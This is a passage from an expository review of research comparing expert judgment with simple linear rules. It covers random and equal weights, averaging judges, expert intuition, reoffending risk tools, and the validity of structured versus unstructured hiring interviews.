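The results also depend on whether researchers give the judge a list of cue values or leave the judge to find and assess the cues. Judges who had to find the cues had an average C of .13, compared with .03 for those who received a list, and the gain from modelling them was half as large (.05 instead of .10). An interviewer who meets an applicant is more like the judges who had to find the cues. Such averages probably understate both the judges' accuracy and the gain from modelling them, because measurement error lowers the correlations, as *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies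 in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* points out.

A later meta-analysis, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), again found that models of judges outperformed the judges. The models succeeded more when the standard was an objective outcome than when it was a test score or someone's subjective judgment. This is a reason to expect a smaller gain in essay marking, where the standard is usually other people's opinion.

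### Random weights in hiring

In *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, Yu and Kuncel (2020) used random weights to test how much consistency helps when the weights themselves have no merit. Their three datasets covered 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed the candidates with interviews, tests and group exercises, rated each one on seven dimensions such as leadership and communication, and then given an overall rating. Supervisors later rated the candidates' job performance.

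A computer drew seven random weights between 0 and .5 and used them to compute a weighted sum of each candidate's seven ratings. It repeated this 10,000 times, applying the same weights to every candidate within a run. In another 10,000 runs, it drew new weights for each candidate, so the rule differed from one candidate to the next. The table shows how well each method's totals correlated with job performance; the figures for the random methods are averages.

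| Method | Company A (231 people) | Company B, 1980s (195 people) | Company B, 1990s (421 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists' overall ratings | .17 | .16 | .13 |
| Random weights, new for each candidate | .09 | .16 | .12 |
| Random weights, same for everyone | .18 | .34 | .24 |
| Plain sum | .19 | .33 | .22 |
| Best-fitting weights | .25 | .40 | .30 |

At Company B, the random but consistent weights beat the psychologists in all 10,000 runs in both datasets. At Company A, they won 77% of the runs, but by so little on average that the result is close to a tie. Overfitting inflates the figures for the best-fitting weights, and correcting for it lowers Company A's figure from .25 to about .18, no better than the plain sum.

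Random weights work this well because they are all positive and someone had already picked seven qualities that matter in a manager. Even if the seven ratings were unrelated to one another, a total with weights drawn this way would typically correlate about .87 with the plain sum. As in the study of Hodgkin's disease, the formula also depended on the experts' own ratings.

In the 1980s data, the psychologists must have either changed their weights from candidate to candidate or relied on something outside the seven ratings that misled them. Even the worst of the 10,000 consistent sets of weights reached .20, while the psychologists reached .16. Almost any consistent policy that gave each rating some positive weight would have done better than they did.

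The shifting may reflect differences between psychologists rather than changes within any one of them. Each dataset pools the work of 23 to 30 psychologists, and at Company A each assessed about nine candidates on average. If one psychologist cares most about leadership and another about judgment, their overall ratings won't be comparable even if each is consistent. Yu and Kuncel had too few candidates per psychologist to separate the two kinds of inconsistency. Either kind does the company the same harm, and a shared formula would remove both.

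### Averaging several judges

A firm that doesn't want a formula can reduce inconsistency by averaging independent ratings. One psychologist rates a profile too high because she is tired and another rates it too low because he has just seen a worse one, and the two errors partly cancel. If all the judges spread their ratings equally widely, the accuracy of the average of k judges is

r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1) × a)

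where r is the typical judge's correlation with the outcome and a is the average correlation between two judges' ratings. In Goldberg's data r was .28 and the average of all 29 psychologists reached .35, which implies that a was about .63. Two psychologists would then reach .31, the same as the typical model of a single one. Four would reach .33. However many more joined, the average could never get past r/√a, which is about .35.

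The limit exists because averaging doesn't cancel errors that the judges share. If every member of an admissions committee overrates confident talkers, averaging ten members' scores will repeat that mistake more consistently than averaging three. In Goldberg's data, averaging raised consistency from .77 to .89 but the match of weights only from .68 to .72. The same limit applies to averaging repeated scores from one AI judge and to models of judges. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Cronbach and Gleser that a formula built from judges with shared misconceptions will reproduce them.

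A model fitted to the average judgment of all 29 psychologists was slightly less accurate than the average itself (.33 versus .35). Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the model could correct little, and it lost some of the psychologists' valid knowledge. The model still saves labor, because the 29 psychologists have to read only enough profiles to estimate its weights, rather than every profile.

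Using only the best judge would take even less effort, but Goldberg found no dependable way to identify that judge without knowing the outcomes. Psychologists' agreement with the group was an unreliable guide to their accuracy, and their consistency was unrelated to it.

### When intuition becomes accurate

Daniel Kahneman studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein studied experts, such as fire commanders, who make good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. They describe intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back something the expert has learned. This works only in a regular environment, where the cues indicate what will happen, and only for people who have had enough opportunity to learn them. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, add that the feedback has to be immediate and accurate.

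Buildings give warning signs before they collapse, and a fire commander who predicts a collapse soon sees whether he was right. Poker also has regular patterns, despite the luck involved, because good bets make money over many hands. Long-range political forecasting lacks that regularity, and experienced experts have done no better at it than well-informed newspaper readers. An admissions officer works with information that is only moderately useful for predicting how students will do. She hears how they turned out years later, if at all, and never hears about those she rejected.

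Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed good at predicting which patients would get typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he made his predictions come true by infecting them.

Even accurate feedback on outcomes may teach people less than one would expect. When a promising student fails, it is hard to know which cue was misleading, or whether any was. In the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, people's achievement rose by an average of .18 over about 100 practice judgments, but there was no evidence that hearing the outcomes contributed to the gain. Telling people how each cue was related to the outcome did help them weight cues correctly and apply those weights consistently. These findings don't contradict Kahneman and Klein, because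 a hundred judgments in a laboratory are very different from a career of fighting fires. But they do suggest that an admissions committee would learn more from a table of past students' test scores and grades than from hearing how individual students did.

Kahneman and Klein also draw on James Shanteau's 1992 review of professions. Livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and chess masters showed real expertise. Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, admissions officers, court judges and personnel selectors performed poorly. Many of the professions that researchers have compared with formulas are on the second list, so the formulas' record may not carry over to livestock judges. Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists because they are skilled at some parts of their work but not others.

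Experts can't tell by introspection which parts those are. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would do. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity, but he felt just as confident about the next candidate.

Some intuitions do hold up when researchers investigate them. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot babies with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers asked them about particular cases and compiled a list of signs, some of them new to the medical literature and a few the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the signs, and new nurses now learn them in training. In the lens equation, such knowledge counts towards C until someone writes the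 signs down, after which a formula can use them as cues.

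## Rules fitted to outcomes and rules written by experts

The neonatal nurses' list of warning signs began as expert opinion, and hospitals had better reason to rely on it after nurses elsewhere confirmed the signs. With most rubrics, however, an expert writes down what good work should contain and how many points each item is worth, and nobody compares the totals with later outcomes. Much of the evidence for mechanical judgment comes from rules like Sarbin's equation, whose weights he estimated from students with known grades. If rules beat experts mainly because they are fitted to outcomes, their success is weak evidence for rubrics that have not been.

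Rules have three sources. Statisticians estimate outcome-fitted rules from cases with known outcomes. Experts write other rules from what they know or believe about the task. A third kind of rule, a model of the judge, comes from an expert's past verdicts, and some developers now learn rubrics for AI judges in a similar way, from people's preferences. Whoever makes a rule has to decide which cues count, in which direction, and how much. An expert might choose the cues and their directions and leave a statistician to estimate the weights.

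### Random and equal weights

In 1971 Robyn Dawes believed that models of judges predict better than the judges because they apply an expert's valid principles consistently. If that fully explained their advantage, an expert's weights should also predict better than random ones. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, describes a research assistant's test of this. The assistant fixed only the direction of each cue, so that a higher test score always counted in an applicant's favour, and let a computer draw the size of each weight at random. The 10,000 formulas he built for each data set predicted about as well, on the whole, as the models of experts, and equal weights predicted better still.

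The table shows the correlations with the outcome, taken from Dawes's later article, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). The first row uses Goldberg's psychiatric patients, and the last uses the ellipses from Yntema and Torgerson's experiment.

| Task | Judges | Model of the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases | Fitted weights, uncorrected |
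|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (861 patients, 11 cues) | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 | .46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students (10 cues), judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 | .69 |
| Faculty ratings of 111 Oregon students (3 cues) | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 | .54 |
| Value of ellipses (3 cues) | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – | .97 |

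Equal weights beat both the average judge and the average model of a judge in every row. They must also beat the average random formula, because averaging many random formulas gives equal weights, and averaging formulas improves accuracy just as averaging judges does.

Fitted weights predicted new cases better than equal weights only for the psychiatric patients, who numbered 78 per cue. The Illinois sample had nine students per cue. At Oregon, Dawes fitted the weights to half the students, about 18 per cue, and they predicted worse than equal weights by .10, though a gap that size could be luck with so few students.

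The table contains less evidence than five independent tests would. Two rows use the same students, and the experimenters' formula for the ellipses treated the three features symmetrically, so equal weights were bound to do well there. Weights can also matter, since equal weights in the first row had about a quarter less validity than fitted weights. One likely reason is that some cues worked against each other. A high schizophrenia score was evidence for psychosis and a high depression score was evidence against it, but distressed patients tend to score high on both.

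Dawes also tried a rule that he had not fitted to outcomes. When a physician asked whether he could predict how well the physician and his wife got along, Dawes proposed subtracting their rate of fighting from their rate of lovemaking. In data that a colleague had already collected on 42 couples, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, compared with only two of the 30 happy couples. Among 27 people at Oregon, the difference between the two rates correlated .40 with their self-rated happiness, although neither rate alone was a significant predictor.

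In the study of loan officers and bankruptcies, the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 48 of the 60 firms correctly, compared with about 44 for the average officer. Dawes may have noticed this ratio because it happened to suit those 60 firms, so this example is weaker evidence than the marital one, which other researchers repeated with new couples.

### Why equal weights do so well

Suppose that three cues are uncorrelated with each other and all on the same scale, and that the best weights for predicting an outcome are 3, 2 and 1. To find how closely another set of weights agrees with the best ones, multiply the matching weights, add the products, and divide by the square root of each set's sum of squares. For equal weights this gives

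(3 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 1) / (√14 × √3) = 6 / 6.48 = .93

Equal weights therefore keep about 93% of the validity these cues can provide. If the best weights reach a correlation of .50 with the outcome, equal weights reach .46.

Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, gave a general argument for this. If a rule gives a cue the weight a when the best weight is β, it explains (β − a)² less of the variation in the outcome. Because the error is squared, small errors make little difference. With a best weight of .9, using .8 or 1.0 loses only 1% of the variance. When cues are uncorrelated, their losses add up. Wainer supposed that each best weight was equally likely to lie anywhere between .25 and .75, gave every cue a weight of .5, and concluded that the expected loss for k cues was below k/96.

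That figure is too low by a factor of two, because the proof leaves out the step that turns a sum over the interval into an average. The correct expected loss is k/48, or about 6% of the variance with three cues. This is still small compared with the roughly 81% of the variance that three uncorrelated cues with such weights would explain.

The range of weights is a more serious problem. Wainer calls it "no real restriction", but four uncorrelated cues with weights like these would on average explain more than 100% of the variance, which is impossible. In hiring, where a whole formula might correlate .40 or .50 with job performance, most of the best weights must be smaller. If they lie between 0 and .5, equal weights lose about a quarter of the variance that the cues could explain and keep about 87% of the validity. Wainer advises dropping cues with very small weights, but someone writing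 a rule without outcome data can't tell which cues those are.

Equal weights also avoid overfitting, and a few outliers can't distort them. Dawes cites simulations in which fitted weights needed 15 or 20 cases per cue before they predicted new cases better than equal weights did. The number depends on how predictable the outcome is. In the example above, under the stricter correction for overfitting, fitted weights need about 40 cases to match equal weights if the three cues together correlate .50 with the outcome, and about 115 if they correlate .30.

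Grann and Långström (2007), in *Actuarial Assessment of Violence Risk*, tested four ways of weighting ten known risk factors, such as previous violence and employment problems, on 404 Swedish offenders with personality disorders or schizophrenia. The methods ranged from a simple points system to a neural network. None improved on counting the factors equally, and the more elaborate methods lost more accuracy on new cases.

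Weights that experts choose usually make little difference either. In the tutorial's hiring example, an expert gave the ability test and the interview double weight. If the four cues were uncorrelated, the weighted totals would correlate .95 with a plain sum, so one could hardly predict much better than the other. Meijer and colleagues report that expert weights and equal weights tend to give very similar results in practice.

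Sackett and colleagues found an exception in 2017. When one cue is strong and the others are weak, a plain sum can predict worse than the strong cue alone. If a test correlates .50 with performance and a questionnaire unrelated to the test correlates .10, their sum correlates only .42. A rubric author makes the same mistake by giving a minor criterion full points.

### Missing and mistaken criteria

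Errors in choosing cues reduce validity much more than errors in weighting them. Suppose the three-cue rule leaves out the strongest cue and adds up the other two. The rule then has only (2 + 1) / (√14 × √2), or 57%, of the achievable validity. Even ideal weights for the remaining two cues would raise this only to 60%. If the rule includes the strongest cue but counts it in the wrong direction, the sum is −3 + 2 + 1 = 0, and the rule has no validity.

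An author who has the right three cues can weight them very badly and still do better than this. Weights of 1, 2 and 3, in exactly the reverse of the correct order, keep 71%. Adding one worthless cue to the three good ones, with equal weight, lowers the share from 93% to 80%, and adding three lowers it to about 65%.

Correlations among the cues change these figures considerably. In the table, the best weights are always 3, 2 and 1, and each entry is the share of the achievable validity that a rule keeps.

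| Rule | Uncorrelated cues | Each pair correlates .50 | Each pair correlates −.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 93% | 98% | 81% |
| Weights in the wrong order (1, 2, 3) | 71% | 92% | 30% |
| Strongest cue missing, the others equal | 57% | 87% | 9% |
| Strongest cue reversed, the others equal | 0% | 42% | −35% |

Leaving out a cue matters less when good qualities go together, because the remaining cues carry much of the same information. If students with high test scores also have high grades, for example, the grades partly stand in for a missing test score. Every mistake does more harm when the qualities are negatively correlated. Negative correlations are common among people who have already passed a selection, as Dawes notes, because a student who got in with poor grades usually had something else to make up for them. They also arise when the qualities themselves conflict. A longer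 answer to a medical question can be more complete but harder to follow, and a rubric that rewards only completeness will favour answers that patients can't use.

Dawes's article includes a case that is closer to rubric writing than predicting grades is, because nobody had an outcome to fit. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to replace their ammunition with hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. Each side brought ballistics experts to defend or attack particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, asked the policymakers what a bullet should do, and they named three criteria: stop an attacker from shooting back, avoid serious injury, and avoid harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman suggested equal ones. The bullet chosen this way stopped attackers better than the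 existing one and was less likely to injure people, and the city council accepted it.

Only eight of the bullets were worth considering. For each of the rest, some other bullet was at least as good on both stopping power and harm, and better on one of them. The criteria had therefore ruled out the rest before anyone discussed weights, and any sensible weights would have picked one of the eight. But the ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost the same, because both depended on how deeply a bullet penetrated, so counting both criteria meant counting penetration twice. A rubric can also count one feature of an answer twice when two criteria reward it in different words.

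Both Dawes and Wainer recommend equal weights when no outcome is available. Dawes's example is a student's professional fulfilment, which nobody could assess until some 20 years after the doctorate. The advice is reasonable, but the evidence for it comes from studies that did have outcomes and mostly used cues already known to be relevant from earlier research or long experience. Those studies show that a rule can do without fitted weights if its cues and their directions are right, but they can't show that an expert working without outcomes will get them right.

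### Tools for predicting reoffending

Criminologists have compared fitted and expert-written rules more directly than most other researchers have. A fitted risk tool, which they call actuarial, contains items that predicted reoffending in earlier samples. Other tools contain items that experts chose on theoretical grounds. Some of these have a fixed scoring rule. With others, assessors rate every item and then judge the overall risk themselves, a method called structured professional judgment.

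Hanson and Morton-Bourgon (2007), in *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders*, pooled 79 samples of people released after a sexual offence. They excluded tests on the samples used to develop a tool, so overfitting doesn't inflate the fitted tools' measured accuracy. The table gives the gap, in standard deviations, between the average scores of those who reoffended and those who didn't. If scores follow bell curves, a gap of .42 corresponds to an AUC of about .62, .70 to about .69, and 1.13 to about .79.

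| Method | Sexual reoffending | Any violent reoffending | Any reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted tool designed for that outcome | .70 | .85 | 1.13 |
| Expert-written tool designed for that outcome, with a scoring rule | .66 | too few studies | 1.08 |
| Structured professional judgment | .42 | .31 | .24 |
| Unstructured judgment | .43 | .18 | .22 |

For predicting sexual reoffending, expert-written tools with a scoring rule were nearly as accurate as fitted tools, and chance could easily explain the difference. The gap is also small for reoffending of any kind, but the accuracy figure for each type of tool comes from only three studies, and including one outlying study lowers the figure for expert-written tools from 1.08 to .88.

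Structured professional judgment predicted sexual reoffending no better than unstructured judgment unless an outlying study is included, which raises its figure from .42 to .57. Its lists were designed for sexual offences, which partly explains its weak results on other crimes.

Experts compared better with a simple rule in a smaller set of five studies than in most of the hiring comparisons. Assessors in these studies rated the same items, and the researchers compared the assessors' overall judgments with a simple sum. The judgments averaged .93 and the sums .82, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 375 offenders, some of whom appear in two of the studies. The sum did better in two studies, both master's projects in which inexperienced students made the judgments. Rating a fixed list of relevant facts first may make it harder for assessors to give weight to irrelevant ones.

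The good results of expert-written tools may not carry over fully to rubrics, because the experts who wrote those tools could read decades of research on who reoffends. *The RRASOR, Static-99R and Static-2002R All Add Incrementally to the Prediction* (2011) finds that the items in fitted tools such as Static-99 overlap considerably with those in the SVR-20, an expert-written list. Both kinds of tool use facts such as prior criminal history. Experts who choose from cues that outcome studies have already examined are in a much better position than experts who write criteria from scratch.

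Overlap may also explain an odd result that Hanson and Morton-Bourgon cite. Kroner, Mills and Reddon (2005), in *A Coffee Can, factor analysis, and prediction of antisocial behavior*, made new scales from randomly chosen items of four established instruments, and these predicted general reoffending as well as the originals. Random choice works when nearly every item in the pool is relevant and many reflect the same underlying tendencies. Choosing at random from everything an expert could think of would be a poor way to write a rubric.

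In child protection, fitting the rules to outcomes seems to have helped more. Baird and Wagner (2000), in *Relative Validity of Actuarial- and Consensus-Based Risk Assessment Systems*, compared a fitted tool with two systems whose items were chosen by expert consensus. The fitted tool was better at separating families with high and low rates of later maltreatment. But social workers using the consensus systems made the final judgment, so the difference could come from the experts' items, the way workers combined them, or both.

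### Biased outcomes and unchecked beliefs

A fitted rule can only be as good as the outcome it was fitted to. In the sex-offender studies, fitted tools designed for sexual reoffending scored .56 at predicting reoffending of any kind, about half of the 1.13 for tools designed for that purpose. Expert-written tools for sexual reoffending scored .53. Aiming at the wrong outcome therefore reduced accuracy far more than having experts write the tool did. A firm that fits a hiring rule to first-year sales, when it wants people who will one day run the company, could lose as much accuracy without noticing, because the rule will still predict sales.

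Outcome records can also be biased. Police and courts never learn of many offences, so a tool fitted to reconvictions predicts a mixture of offending and getting caught. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely than others, the tool will overrate its residents' risk, and a test against the same police records won't reveal the error. Static-99 had a gap of .94 in British studies and .58 in Canadian ones. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon suspect that Britain's more complete criminal records explain part of the difference. They also cite a Swedish study in which the tool predicted reoffending among European offenders but did not significantly predict it among African and Asian offenders. Missing records or real differences between the groups could explain that result.

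Fitted rules also become outdated. Each Static-99 score comes with an estimated probability of reoffending, and *Alice In Actuarial-Land* examines how those estimates have changed. A tool's ranking of people tends to hold up better than its probabilities, which shift when crime rates or reporting habits do. A parole board that only wants to know which prisoners are the riskiest can therefore use a tool with outdated probabilities, but a court deciding whether someone's risk exceeds a legal threshold needs current ones.

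Expert-written rules avoid the bias of an outcome measure because they aren't fitted to one. They depend instead on experts' beliefs, which ordinary practice corrects poorly. Dawes points out that people remember their successful predictions better than their failures, and that some predictions, like the typhoid physician's, are partly self-fulfilling. An admissions officer may take credit for choosing a student who does well, although another student could have done as well with the same teaching. Unstructured assessments of sex offenders did not become more accurate between 1970 and 1998, though this trend rests on only nine studies.

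Putting beliefs in writing makes them easier to test, because researchers can check each criterion separately against outcomes. *Predictors of Sexual Recidivism* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2004) did this for many supposed risk factors, using 95 studies of more than 31,000 sexual offenders. Deviant sexual interests predicted new sexual offences, but so did a general antisocial orientation, which includes an unstable way of life and a history of breaking rules. An expert who attributed sexual offending only to sexual interests would have left the antisocial factors off the list, and the resulting scores would not have revealed the omission.

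## Structured and unstructured interviews

An interviewer chose the questions and judged the answers before the clerk scored the university applicant by a fixed rule. A structured interview also has rules for choosing the questions and judging the answers. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever seems useful, follows up on whatever seems interesting, and usually finishes with one overall impression.

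### The parts of a structured interview

Suppose a software firm wants to hire customer-support staff. It starts with a job analysis, for example by asking supervisors to describe occasions when someone did the job very well or very badly. Several of them mention calls from angry clients. The firm therefore writes a question on this, and its interviewers put it to every candidate in the same words: "Tell me about a time when you had to deal with an angry client." It also writes a rating scale with a sample answer, or anchor, at several points. An invented scale for this question could look like this:

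| Rating | Sample answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Argued with the client, or passed the call to a colleague without explaining the problem |
| 3 | Stayed polite and fixed the immediate fault, but never found out why the client was so angry |
| 5 | Let the client finish, found the cause, said what would happen and when, and checked afterwards that it had |

The interviewer rates the answer to each question on this scale. If there are six questions, a clerk adds the ratings for a total between 6 and 30.

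Unlike the question about the angry client, which is about past behaviour, a situational question asks what the candidate would do in an imagined case. *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994) mentions one in which the candidate must choose between winning a coveted award for cutting costs and helping a co-worker who will make the company a large profit.

Two interviews can both count as structured and have little in common. *Structured interviews* (Huffcutt and Murphy, 2023) cites a count of up to 18 elements of structure, of which the typical structured interview uses about six. Some firms write careful questions but use a plain rating scale without sample answers. Others let interviewers wait until the end to give any ratings, and firms differ on whether interviewers may ask follow-up questions.

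### Validity by degree of structure

Huffcutt and Arthur (1994), in *Hunter and Hunter (1984) Revisited*, sorted studies of interviews for entry-level jobs into four levels of structure. At the lowest level, interviewers asked whatever they liked and gave a global rating. At the highest, they asked everyone exactly the same questions, without follow-ups, and rated each answer against sample answers. After statistical corrections, the average correlations between interview ratings and job performance were .20, .35, .56 and .57, from the lowest level to the highest. Validity barely rose between the top two levels, so a firm that already has prepared questions and scoring criteria may gain little by forbidding follow-up questions.

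McDaniel and colleagues published a larger collection in the same year, with 245 correlations from 86,311 people, and divided the interviews into just two groups. Structured interviews correlated .44 with job performance and unstructured ones .33, again after corrections. The raw correlations were .24 and .18.

That advantage depended on how performance was measured. Among interviews about job-related matters, structured ones did better (.51 versus .38) when supervisors had rated performance specially for the research. Unstructured interviews did slightly better (.41 versus .37) when researchers relied on a firm's routine appraisals. They were also slightly ahead for performance in training (.36 versus .34), although a single study supplied about 80% of the people in the unstructured group. McDaniel and colleagues trusted the research ratings more, because company politics and leniency affect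 routine appraisals. But only nine of the studies of unstructured interviews used research ratings, and they covered 531 people in total.

The unstructured interviews in these studies were also more systematic than most, because a researcher can't calculate a correlation unless the interviewer records a number. Many managers just talk with the candidate and decide, and the validity of those interviews is probably lower than any of these figures.

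A widely cited 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter took .51 for structured interviews and .38 for unstructured ones as the standard estimates. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, lowered them to .42 and .19. Estimates for most other selection methods fell too, leaving the structured interview highest, above cognitive ability tests at .31. At a correlation of .42, the higher-scored of two candidates is the better performer about 64 times in 100, compared with about 56 at .19.

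Part of the change came from newer evidence. In 2014 Huffcutt and colleagues published a new collection of 91 studies, only ten of which were also in the 1994 collection. The table compares the two collections before and after correction. The 1994 rows include only studies with research ratings.

| Collection | Interviews | Uncorrected | Original corrections | 2021 corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
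| 1994 | Structured | .28 | .51 | .37 |
| 1994 | Unstructured | .21 | .38 | .27 |
| 2014 | Structured | .36 | .70 | .45 |
| 2014 | Unstructured | .13 | .36 | .18 |
| Both combined | Structured | – | – | .42 |
| Both combined | Unstructured | – | – | .19 |

The validity of structured interviews is higher than that of unstructured ones by .10 in the older collection and by .27 in the newer one, even when both collections are corrected in the same way. The combined estimate for unstructured interviews is close to the 2014 figure because so few of the people in it come from the older collection.

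### The dispute over range restriction

The original corrections raised the figures so much because of range restriction. A firm that hires only people who interview well never finds out how the others would have performed. Among those it hired, interview scores differ much less than among all applicants, and this lowers the correlation with performance. If a firm takes the better-scoring half of its applicants, the standard deviation of their scores is only about 60% of what it was for the whole pool. Researchers who want the correlation for all applicants can estimate it with

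corrected r = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²)

where U is the standard deviation among applicants divided by the standard deviation among those hired. For the structured interviews in the 1994 collection, r was .37 after a correction for unreliable performance ratings, and the average U was 1.47. The formula turns .37 into .51.

Both sides accept the formula, but Sackett and colleagues object to where U came from. McDaniel's team had only 14 usable estimates of range restriction and applied their average to the whole collection. Such estimates come from studies of applicants, in which the firm may have used the interview to choose whom to hire. In most validity research, however, researchers interview current employees, whom the firm hired in some other way, and compare their interview scores with their job performance. If the firm hired the top half of applicants on a method that correlates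 .50 with the new interview, the standard deviation of interview scores falls by only about 8%.

*Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 80% of the studies in such collections use current employees. The usual practice therefore applied a large correction to many studies that needed almost none. The 2014 collection treated its studies of employees separately. However, it assumed that the firms had hired 5% of applicants, while the range restriction in its studies of applicants implied a hiring rate of about 50%.

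Sackett and colleagues left range restriction uncorrected where they couldn't estimate it, reasoning that a small underestimate is better than a large overestimate. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, challenged the case for leaving studies of employees uncorrected. Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, went further and called the resulting ranking of methods flawed and misleading. They argue that if one method's studies had more range restriction than another's, a difference between the uncorrected figures may reflect how strictly the firms had selected people rather than how well the methods work.

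This objection could apply to interviews. Most firms have long used unstructured interviews to hire, so employees in those studies may already have passed a similar interview, and the .19 for unstructured interviews would then be too low relative to the .42 for structured ones. When Sackett and colleagues corrected for this indirect restriction and assumed that performance ratings are less reliable, they got .22 and .48, which left the gap almost unchanged. Even with the original corrections, structured interviews were well ahead in both collections. The critics may well be right that all the revised figures are somewhat low, but for anyone deciding whether to structure an interview, the disagreement between the 1994 and 2014 collections matters more than the choice of correction.

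Validity also varies widely around the .42 average. About 80% of structured interviews should have a validity between .18 and .66, so a weak one predicts no better than the average unstructured interview. *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025) is the most recent large collection. It covers more than 30,000 people and finds that interviews explain 9% of the variance in job performance, according to *Are job interviews failing us* (2024) on the trade site Recruiting News Network. That is a correlation of .30, which falls between the two revised averages, though the site presents it as a failure.

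### Questions, ratings and adding up

Researchers have seldom varied one element of interview structure while holding the rest constant. Interviews with standard questions also tend to have standard scales, so even Huffcutt and Arthur's four levels of structure can't separate the effects of the two. Huffcutt and Murphy describe the effects of the individual elements as largely unexplored.

Reliability provides some indirect evidence that better agreement on what an answer is worth explains little of structured interviews' advantage in validity. McDaniel and colleagues reported that two people's ratings of the same interview correlated .84 on average if it was structured and .68 if it wasn't. Because the square root of reliability limits validity, an improvement from .68 to .84 would raise validity by only about 11%, for instance from .19 to .21.

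Two people in the same room hear the same answers, however. A candidate who meets another interviewer on another day will get different questions and may answer any repeated ones differently. In 41 estimates from separate interviews of the same applicants, agreement averaged only .52. *A meta-analytic perspective on the valid use of subjective human judgement*, the review of medical school admissions, puts the reliability of traditional interviews at about .42 by this stricter standard. If structure could remove all of that noise, it would multiply validity by 1/√.42, or 1.54, raising it from .19 to .29.

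Consistency alone therefore can't raise validity from .19 to .42. Either structured interviews cover more relevant topics, or the studies of the two kinds of interview differ in some other way. Greater consistency might explain all of the smaller gap in the 1994 collection, because raising validity from .27 to .37 requires reliability to rise from .42 to about .79, which is high but possible.

The commentary *Revisiting predictor criterion construct congruence* suggests that structured interviews do better partly because they are more relevant to the job, citing a 2001 meta-analysis that found they focus more on qualities related to job performance. If so, much of the benefit usually credited to standardization may come from the job analysis, since a firm could ask every candidate the same irrelevant questions and score the answers consistently.

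In a 1988 meta-analysis, Wiesner and Cronshaw found that unstructured interviews had a raw validity of .21 with a panel and .11 with a single interviewer. For structured interviews, the figures were .33 and .35. This is consistent with structure already removing the personal quirks that a panel averages out. But McDaniel and colleagues found a raw validity of .18 for unstructured interviews both with and without a panel.

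There is even less evidence on whether adding up the ratings helps. McDaniel's team and Wiesner and Cronshaw had 59 studies in common. Where a study gave validities for separate aspects of an interview, McDaniel's team used a composite of them, while Wiesner and Cronshaw used the interviewer's overall rating. Their averages were close, at .29 and .26. But many of the studies probably didn't include both, so this comparison could miss a real benefit from adding. Yu and Kuncel's study is more informative. In it, a plain sum of ratings beat the psychologists' overall ratings, but the summed ratings drew on tests and group exercises as well as interviews.

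Even a well-structured interview can misjudge candidates. Huffcutt and Murphy imagine a tax accountant who is excellent at the work but distant in conversation, and who loses the job to a livelier, less able candidate. Sample answers don't prevent this, because a good storyteller can make an ordinary episode sound as if it deserves a 5. Vague questions also make ratings hard to compare. If candidates are asked about dealing with an angry client, one may describe a typical day and another a personal best, so their ratings measure different things. Asking for an occasion when the candidate was particularly effective makes the answers more comparable.

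### When an interview makes predictions worse

A judge who already has good evidence can do worse after holding an interview. In the experiments in *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), students predicted other students' grade averages. They knew each student's earlier grades and also interviewed some of them. Their predictions were less accurate for those they had interviewed.

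In one condition, interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers, and interviewees secretly chose between them at random, so the answers contained no information. Interviewers still formed confident impressions, and Dana wrote in the *New York Times* in 2017 that none had reported noticing anything odd. People who only watched a random interview were nearly as prone to make sense of it. Participants also tended to prefer a random interview to no interview.

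Dana and colleagues give two reasons for these results. One is sensemaking, the ability to fit almost any answer into a coherent story about a person. The other is dilution, in which useless information takes weight away from useful information. Suppose earlier grades correlate .50 with later grades, and an interviewer's impression is unrelated to both. If the interviewer gives earlier grades and the impression equal weight, the resulting predictions will correlate with later grades at only .50/√2, or about .35.

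Dilution would also help explain why Grove and colleagues found that experts did worse relative to rules when they had interview data. In the 1994 collection, ratings by interviewers who had seen candidates' test scores had a raw validity of .14, compared with .25 for interviewers who hadn't, even though the scores should have improved their predictions. This also suggests dilution, but the result is tentative because most of the studies didn't report whether interviewers had seen any scores.

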